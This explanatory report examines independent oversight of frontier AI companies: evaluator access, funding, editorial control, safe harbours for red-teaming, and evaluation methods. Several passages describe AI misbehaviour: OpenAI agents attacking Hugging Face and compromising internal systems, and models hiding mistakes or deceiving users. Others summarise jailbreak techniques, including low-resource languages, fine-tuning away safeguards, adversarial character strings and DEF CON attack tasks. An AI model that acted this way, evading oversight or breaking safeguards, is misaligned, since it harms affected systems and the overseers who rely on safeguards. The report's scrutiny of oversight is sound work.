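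Less is known about Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic had named as its first embedded evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, these evaluators would be able to observe training and speak with staff. Because this is a plan, it is too early to judge Faculty's access by it.

OpenAI announced its own evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work is more specific than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will study whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether it would show in the models' reasoning. For the first stage, OpenAI agreed to provide selected checkpoints, relevant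 training data, and records of how staff intervened in training, which is much of what Apollo asked for in July.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within one run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. The two have provisionally agreed to a broader review of OpenAI's monitoring, but the scope of that review was still undecided. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes on-site work to assess whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception. A second stage of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include examining how test results affect release decisions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will help with debugging as well as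 alignment, which sounds more like a joint engineering project than a check on the company.

None of this gives assessors the access an employee has. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo's team can speak freely only with approved employees. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantial. OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, contrasts these terms with METR's view that outsiders should ideally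 have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

The rule that the company must be told before an evaluator talks to an employee may matter more than the missing files. Evaluators usually learn which files to ask for from employees who know about them, and the rule makes uneasy employees less likely to mention them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, notes another gap, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still welcomes the work and considers the four groups good choices. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in October. Balesni had watched outside evaluators bargain with the company over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, nobody had a good answer.

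OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving access to the tools and models that matter most for its main safety claims. That seems a fair defence of the pilots, which give access to parts of training that ordinary pre-release tests never reach, but it doesn't justify calling the access employee-like.

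### Why companies refuse

Companies worry that evaluators will leak sensitive information or have it stolen. Charnock and colleagues take this seriously. An evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model to assist a cyberattack, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. Attackers also target evaluators. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models, and that attackers had later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information.

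Trade secrets are a harder problem. Token probabilities, for instance, can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to.

Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence, such as a trick that makes training more efficient. A company can protect bulk secrets by keeping the work on its own computers and limiting how much anyone can copy out. But once an evaluator has heard a short secret, the company can only rely on a confidentiality agreement. This is probably the best argument for keeping outsiders off the company's Slack, where short secrets are common. Even so, Anthropic has accepted a similar risk with METR, and financial auditors and chip manufacturers handle comparable secrets for competing clients.

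Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and explain undocumented code, and the people who can do this are usually busy with the next launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person for evaluators, so that each project doesn't begin with weeks of negotiation. They conclude that companies can probably manage all these problems with methods other industries already use. That is more convincing for security than for staff time, since a good evaluator will always have more questions for staff to answer.

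### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret. If they send the questions to a company's model over the internet, the company could keep them and train its next model on them. If they ask for the model's weights instead, the company has to hand over its most valuable property. In August 2026 Google tried a way to avoid both problems. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares it to an exam that the student can't see in advance.

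AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, with unpublished safety questions from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that connected the two sides.

The test took place in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Both sides submitted their code and approved each other's. The hardware then issued an *attestation*, a signed record of what the enclave was running. Google's weights and the evaluators' questions, both encrypted, went in only after that. The model answered inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its run.

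But Google didn't want to share all of the code, because it showed how Google runs its models. And AVERI couldn't reasonably approve a program that might send its questions back to Google. So parts of the code were hidden, and the hidden parts could use only a list of approved operations, none of which could reach the network. In principle, AVERI could then trust the program without reading the hidden parts.

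In practice the pilot fell short of this. MINT Research, citing the joint technical report, says that rewriting all of Gemini's code to fit the rules was too much work, so some of it stayed hidden and unrestricted. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating software to confirm that it matched what Google had published. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, so the evaluators still had to trust Google on what the attestation was meant to prove.

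The method therefore reduces the need for trust without removing it. It also protects only fairly shallow access. The evaluators saw the model's answers but not its internals or training, and an enclave doesn't help with questions about the company's conduct. The participants published no safety score for Gemini because they were testing the procedure. The model fitted on one processor, but the largest models need many, and the team wants to try that next. The encryption slows the computation by less than 5 per cent. Most of the work went into legal agreements and code review, so for now the technique saves little staff time.

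## Who chooses, pays and can publish

The Gemini pilot kept Google from reading AVERI's questions, but that didn't show whether Google DeepMind had paid for the evaluation. When someone asked about this on X, Miles Brundage replied that AVERI had taken no compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The question was fair, because evaluators with excellent access can still write a misleading report, depending on who chose them, who pays them, who controls what they publish, and what happens to them after they deliver bad news.

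Published reports can give a skewed picture even if nobody lies and every sentence in them is true. Suppose two honest evaluators test the same model, and each finds that it hid a mistake in 6 of 200 runs. One calls this rare, while the other calls it an unsolved problem and asks for another month. If the company decides whom to invite next time, it will probably prefer the first, and after a few years most published reports will come from people who are relaxed about such results. An evaluator who needs the next contract may also decide that the extra month isn't worth an argument. A company lawyer may cut the six transcripts because they reveal how the model reasons, and employees who have seen the same behaviour in daily use may keep quiet to avoid trouble.

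### Who gets the invitation

AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators. Anthropic chose Faculty, and OpenAI chose the four groups it announced in November 2026. Experts have called this a threat to the evaluators' independence, according to Reuters.

Companies that choose their evaluators also influence the terms of the work. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, says the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator can refuse, but the company can then ask somebody else or launch without an outside test.

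For example, SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and reduced the scope of its work to fit, but then got only four. Several evaluators, including SecureBio, have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reported the shortfall in a disclosure that the standard calls for, which was useful to readers but came too late to give SecureBio more time.

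The field is also small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, said that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the companies. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against the risk of bias.

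A rule against all such ties would probably make evaluations worse, because it would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. If someone other than the company chose the evaluator, the friendships would remain, but the company could no longer go back to whichever evaluator it had found easiest to work with.

### What evaluators live on

The best-known evaluators have recently found it easier to raise money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

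METR accepts free use of models instead of payment, and this can be worth a lot. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its team used about $400,000 of free credits in six days while investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. METR can't pay salaries with credits, but its staff could not have analysed that much material without them. METR has acknowledged that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

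AVERI has a similar policy. It refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but accepts credits from six companies, including Google DeepMind.

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment in cash, credits or both, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that an auditor might wonder "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

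Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty's embedded evaluators. Anthropic said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, so a harsh report from Faculty could hurt sales that another part of Accenture is trying to make. According to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address this conflict.

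*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites the precedent of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company whose books it also audited. The firm overlooked signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client. There is no evidence that Faculty has overlooked anything, and its work had barely begun that autumn, but its incentives are similar. Better disclosure would at least let readers take those incentives into account.

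Donations don't remove every doubt either. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR's philanthropic funding could be traced to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation owns shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covers the allegation without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the foundation holds all the shares and that they bring him no personal benefit. Bass also named the grant-maker Coefficient Giving as part of the funding chain, but its chief executive said the shares had not literally gone there. Even if Bass were right about the route, the tie would be much weaker than a fee from Anthropic, which could stop paying after one bad report.

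### What OpenAI's contracts said in 2025

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. It called them illustrative, and differences in wording suggest they come from more than one contract.

One clause lets assessors use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, they don't disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and they submit the work to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

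OpenAI says that it reviews publications to protect confidential information and to ensure that they are factually accurate. Both aims are sensible, because an evaluator might reveal a trade secret without recognising it or misdescribe the version of the model that it tested. But the clause gives OpenAI more power than these aims require. It doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse, and the excerpts set no deadline for an answer. The published terms wouldn't stop OpenAI from delaying a report until people had lost interest in the model.

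A company can also easily mistake a disagreement over interpretation for a factual error. If an evaluator writes that a model hid its mistakes in 60 of 200 runs when the number was 6, the company should insist on a correction. If the evaluator writes that 6 in 200 is alarming, the company may sincerely think this is inaccurate too. With the right to approve publication, it can block the report until the evaluator changes either statement.

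The definition of confidential information matters even more. It covers OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work the assessor created using them. A model version is non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the proposed publication date.

Suppose an assessor finds that an early checkpoint deceives its users, and OpenAI retrains the model and releases a later version. The early checkpoint is still non-public, so the finding remains confidential even though the product is on sale. Readers would learn about the problem, and could ask whether retraining fixed it, only if OpenAI agreed to disclose it. Anthropic faced a similar choice when Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and it published that advice.

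Another excerpt gives researchers more freedom to publish. It lifts most confidentiality after two years, although trade secrets stay protected, and it exempts academic findings about the public version. An evaluator could therefore repeat a test after launch and publish the new result if the problem is still there.

One definition also makes the terms of the agreement confidential. An assessor who had signed it could not have told readers that OpenAI had to approve the report. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the terms voluntarily. It also points out that METR, Apollo and Irregular have all published reports after its review, so the approval clause hasn't blocked every report. We can't tell from the published reports whether there were others that OpenAI refused to approve or that an assessor chose not to submit.

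Some evaluators try to keep companies from quoting them selectively. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so that its findings aren't taken out of context. This helps only if the evaluator is free to publish.

### The argument over editorial control

The question became public in September 2026, when Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. The same month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter, asking for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI.

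Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies were still seeking it on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

To keep embedded evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals, the companies discussed having employees watch them at work and barring them from working at another company at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but an evaluator who can work for only one company depends on that company's goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie list this kind of reliance among the threats to independence and recommend that assessors who work with a single company rotate after a set period.

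Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately characterise "all" of its discussions, which leaves open that it characterised some of them accurately. The company said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models operate.

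A new firm's inexperience is a good reason to let Anthropic comment on its draft, but a much weaker reason to let Anthropic approve it, since the firm can correct its mistakes after hearing about them. New firms also have less bargaining power to resist Anthropic and less of a reputation to lose by giving in.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. If OpenAI sticks to this, it is a real change from the 2025 approval clause, but the practical effect depends on what counts as confidential. Embedded evaluators spend most of their time on unreleased models, and the 2025 definition of confidential information covered everything those models produced.

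A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what readers need to judge a risk. For example, the details of how a company trained its model may be valuable to a competitor and may also be the only explanation of why the model misbehaves.

The agreements that OpenAI announced in November give some evaluators more freedom in what they report. Under the terms that Apollo published, as quoted by thezvi, Apollo will write two reports, each with its methods, its conclusions and the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions.

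A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. Apollo can publish information from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee says that a team ignored a warning about a model, and Apollo finds no document to support this. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can't publish it, but can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, but it also lets the company block publication of testimony that only its own staff can provide.

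Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public has hardly any other way to learn about them. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the month before argued that the structure of these assessments would make it easy for the company to hide things. This criticism seems to apply more strongly to Transluce than to Apollo, which can at least point out the gaps in its own report.

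### The right to leave silently

The four companies that took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, could block METR from disclosing their non-public information but had no right to approve the report's text. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. METR described this arrangement as an improvement on earlier ones in which it had to submit certain reports for approval.

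The agreements also let a company withdraw for any reason until it had approved the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Such withdrawals can distort a public report even if no company changes its wording. Suppose ten companies join an exercise like this, three learn from their private reports that they have a serious problem, and two of those three withdraw. The public report then covers eight companies, one of which has a serious problem, so readers see a rate of 12.5 per cent when the true rate is 30 per cent.

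Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all stayed in METR's exercise, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. METR may well have needed to let companies leave unannounced to get competitors to join something new, which makes the option easier to defend in a pilot than in a regular assessment.

METR was unusually frank about its other compromises. It pushed back on redactions only when they seemed important enough, and noted them in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

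Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice, but it is biased if METR would have kept an equally weak claim that flattered a company. An evaluator can have this bias without noticing. Avoiding comparisons is more clearly harmful, because a company that learns it is behind its rivals has a reason to improve. A reader commented below METR's summary that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator."

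### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave OpenAI more influence over the report. On 29 July 2026, METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six were close to questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

The question was legitimate, and the answer was yes, partly because many of the tasks were impossible to complete as intended. It was also an easier question for OpenAI than some the agreement excluded. The investigators could not assess whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

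OpenAI also set the dates. The period ended on 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, although the agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. METR explained these limits clearly in its report, but a reader who sees only a headline about an "independent investigation" could easily mistake it for a judgment of the whole incident.

The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, and they began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. They received a much fuller set of 1,196 transcripts only on the last visit. These were selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board where the attack was organised.

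The additional data significantly changed the report. For example, the investigators had thought a recurring name in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was usually the name of an agent coordinating much of the work. Had they stopped after two days, they could have published this mistake in good faith. There is no sign that OpenAI held the transcripts back on purpose. Its own investigation was still under way, and METR praised its staff for answering questions during a busy period.

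METR had secured the right at the outset to publish a general description of the scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some background on how the main model had been trained. At the top of the report, METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else that was important to the report's conclusions. Such a statement is valuable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement of what is important.

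METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In a footnote, METR admitted that its staff knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. This affected their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report, though they stood by its claims.

Their concern was partly for the public, which will know less about the next incident if a harsh report means that no company invites investigators again. But an evaluator can make the same argument for milder wording in every report.

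According to CNA, METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms that summer for a pilot of embedded evaluation at OpenAI, publishing only a broad summary and giving up the right to disclose redactions independently.

### After the bad news

Deb Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor and researcher, has named lack of protection against retaliation as a barrier to AI audits, according to Princeton CITP. A company can punish an evaluator in small ways, such as giving less notice before the next launch, providing fewer credits, or not replying to an email. Rumman Chowdhury, who was US Science Envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

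There is some evidence that companies tolerate bad news. Anthropic gave Apollo early access to Claude Opus 4.6 the year after Apollo judged Claude Opus 4 unfavourably, and OpenAI invited METR back after the Hugging Face report. But both evaluators are well known, so dropping either would have attracted attention. A small, little-known firm would be easier to drop.

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report.

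The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information. Balesni and Korbak said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

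Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a rule on confidential information while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly when the information is embarrassing. OpenAI has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell.

Whichever account is right, an employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing the same, and the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this characterisation and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. If employees did withhold information, evaluators would write honest reports without knowing what they had missed.

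### Factory inspections in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to hire a private firm every year to measure their pollution and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed this system for some of the plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

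Researchers randomly assigned roughly half of about 470 plants to a new system, while the rest continued as before. The last column of the table shows the usual practice in AI for comparison.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants in the new system | AI companies in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | A random draw | Usually the company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | The company or the evaluator's donors |
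| The fee | Negotiated with the plant | Fixed in advance | Varies, and some evaluators take none |
| Who checks the auditor's work | Hardly anyone | Other engineers, who repeat a random sample of measurements | Hardly anyone |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay in the second year | None |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants that hadn't hired them, so it is hard to blame the old results on a few dishonest firms. The plants in the new system also reduced their pollution.

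The experiment introduced all these changes together, at least by the second year, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the random draw and how much from the fixed fee, the repeated measurements or the extra pay.

AI evaluators probably also report differently when the company they are checking can't reward or replace them, but the size of the effect is probably different. A chimney's emissions have a legal limit, and a second engineer can return with the same instrument to check the first reading. There is no such limit for deception in a language model, and two careful evaluators may disagree about what to measure, so a slanted judgement is much harder to catch than an invented number.

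A random draw would also work less well for AI than it did in Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and a pool of firms that could all do the same job. AI has a handful of leading companies and a few dozen evaluators with different skills, so a simple draw might send a biologist to examine a company's monitoring software. Drawing only from evaluators qualified for the job would avoid this, if there were enough of them.

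Many of Gujarat's auditors were falsifying measurements for paying clients, whereas METR and AVERI take no fees and disclose many of their compromises. Changing who pays would therefore improve their work less than it improved the Gujarat audits, but it could do more for a commercial firm such as Faculty.

Repeated measurements may be the easiest part of the package to copy. A company could keep the exact version of the model that an evaluator tested and let a second team repeat a random sample of the tests a month later. The first team would know somebody might check its work, and readers would learn how much the result depended on who ran the tests.

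### Paying without choosing

Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to pay into a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that is roughly $10 million to $50 million each, about what large American companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set the requirements for assessors, with advice from industry, academia and civil society.

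Brundage has suggested a simpler rule for financing audits at scale, under which companies "can pay but not select". He said he was most confident of a more modest claim, that the field should adopt some explicit policy before it drifts into relying on the companies' money, with weak standards.

A fund could free small evaluators from depending on one client and would make Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture unnecessary. But the companies would still supply the money, and they could threaten to leave if the fund chose an evaluator they disliked. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, should bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That would be a quick way to start, but it would give the companies early influence over the rules.

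METR needs access to companies' models and staff more than it needs money. Over six months, donors committed more to it than the largest annual contribution in this proposal. It still made concessions to keep its relationships with companies, because no donor can provide that access. A fund would help an evaluator in this position only if companies agreed in advance to admit whomever the fund chose, on standard terms that covered publication as well as access.

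Koivula and Tlaie also propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and sanctions for companies that retaliate. These would be hard for a voluntary fund to enforce against the companies that finance it.

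## Testing without the company's invitation

An outsider who needs nothing from the company can avoid most of these compromises. Once a model is on sale, anybody with an account can decide what to test and publish the results without showing the company a draft. But these testers can't see early versions or training records, and they start too late to influence the launch. They do have more time, because they can keep testing for as long as the model is on sale.

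*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) cites about 20 studies in which outsiders found weaknesses in released models. Some researchers got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others used a company's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards in ways the company couldn't detect. Like most findings by invited testers, these are new ways to cause harms that companies already feared.

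Uninvited testers differ more in the subjects they choose. The artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported in 2024 that Midjourney, an image generator, had a "visual plagiarism problem". This harms artists, who may never have used the product. A company that expects copyright lawsuits has a good reason not to hire anyone to look for evidence of infringement.

### Bans and lawsuits

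Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account, and Southen soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees. Southen co-wrote the safe-harbour paper with 22 others, so this account gives only one side of the dispute. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection suspended researchers, but withholds most details to protect the researchers' anonymity.

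The companies could do this because their terms of service prohibited much of what red-teamers do, such as getting around safeguards or producing hateful text. Midjourney also warned in its terms that if someone's deliberate copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

In the United States, a company might also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted works. Congress passed these laws in 1986 and 1998, and it isn't clear how they apply to somebody who types a clever prompt. But OpenAI has already alleged that the New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, in a request to dismiss the newspaper's lawsuit against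 it.

It is hard to know how much research these threats have prevented. Longpre and colleagues say that researchers choose milder attacks, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. They base this on informal conversations with colleagues, and note that their sample omits people who gave up such research altogether. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that real examples of discouraged research would help the case for legal protection. The suspensions seem to be better documented than the lawsuits.

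### The safe-harbour proposal

In March 2024 an open letter accompanying the paper asked AI companies for two voluntary promises. The *legal safe harbour* is a promise not to sue anyone who does research in good faith and follows the company's disclosure rules. The company would treat the research as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service. The *technical safe harbour* is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to restore accounts that it suspended by mistake.

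In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, so the company could fix the problem before criminals learned of it.

The value of these promises depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this in their existing protections for security researchers. A company with this power could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it. Longpre and colleagues want the decision to depend on the researcher's conduct, which a court could examine afterwards.

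The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and a criminal may send identical prompts. The paper suggests that universities or nonprofits could vouch for accounts in advance, or that companies could review suspensions afterwards. Reviewing suspensions afterwards would be open to more people, but a researcher might lose weeks of work while waiting for a decision. Neither promise protects anyone from criminal prosecution. Producing sexual images of children, for example, can be a crime even if the purpose is to test a filter.

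Before publication, OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. A post by the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that Cohere, another AI developer, allowed adversarial attacks on its service if researchers disclosed the flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise. Meta's and Anthropic's protections covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts.

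Researchers now have more places to report a flaw, but many remain narrow. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems, four of them run by AI developers. Anthropic's system, Google's and one of OpenAI's two took reports of vulnerabilities, while OpenAI's other one took reports of harmful content. Google accepted three of its four categories of prompt attack and sent complaints about content elsewhere. Of the four systems, only Anthropic's accepted anonymous reports. *FLARE-AI* still describes safe harbours as essential, two years after the open letter.

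### One flaw, several companies

In 2023, a group including Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter found that adding a string of apparently random characters to a prompt could break a model's safeguards. Such attacks often work on models from several companies. In a 2025 contest, nearly 2,000 people launched 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and techniques that worked on the most secure models often worked on competing models too, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*.

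Suppose a student finds an attack that works on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. To report it to all three companies, the student has to find three forms, with up to 20 fields on Anthropic's, 10 to 12 on Google's and 7 on OpenAI's form for vulnerabilities. If the student tells only OpenAI, the other two companies may never hear about it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share such reports with competitors. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that even experienced researchers lack clear rules. If the flaw is in a model that other businesses have built into their products, it isn't obvious which of them to tell.

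*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper also led by Longpre, informed a broad view of what people should be able to report. They could report a flaw even if it involved no attacker and had not yet hurt anyone. A disclosure programme on these lines would accept a report of the unequal loan advice given to Emily Clarke and Amina Yusuf as readily as a report of a stolen password. Majumdar and colleagues propose standard report templates and a coordination centre to pass reports on. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models.

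FLARE-AI is an attempt to build a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Reports of such material go to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be illegal. For anything else, the reporter can send the same report to as many developers, security agencies and public databases as they like. The designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

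### What happened at DEF CON

The 2023 exercise at DEF CON was open to the public, but companies had invited the testing. Eight companies lent their models, and 2,244 people attacked them over two and a half days in Las Vegas. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* explains that each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible. The tasks ranged from making a model get sums wrong to extracting a hidden credit card number.

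ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives the success rates for some of them.

| Task | Submissions that judges accepted |
|---|---|
| Make the model get its maths wrong | 76% |
| Make it describe a place that doesn't exist | 61% |
| Make it misstate US law | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects in favour of a minority group | 40% |
| Make it call some group of people less valuable | 24% |
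| Make it excuse human rights violations | 20% |

According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, participants submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded. The 76 per cent for bad maths is therefore the share of claimed successes that judges accepted, and it doesn't show how often the models got sums wrong. Across all tasks, participants held 17,469 conversations, submitted 6,384 and convinced the judges in 2,702, or about 15 per cent of all conversations.

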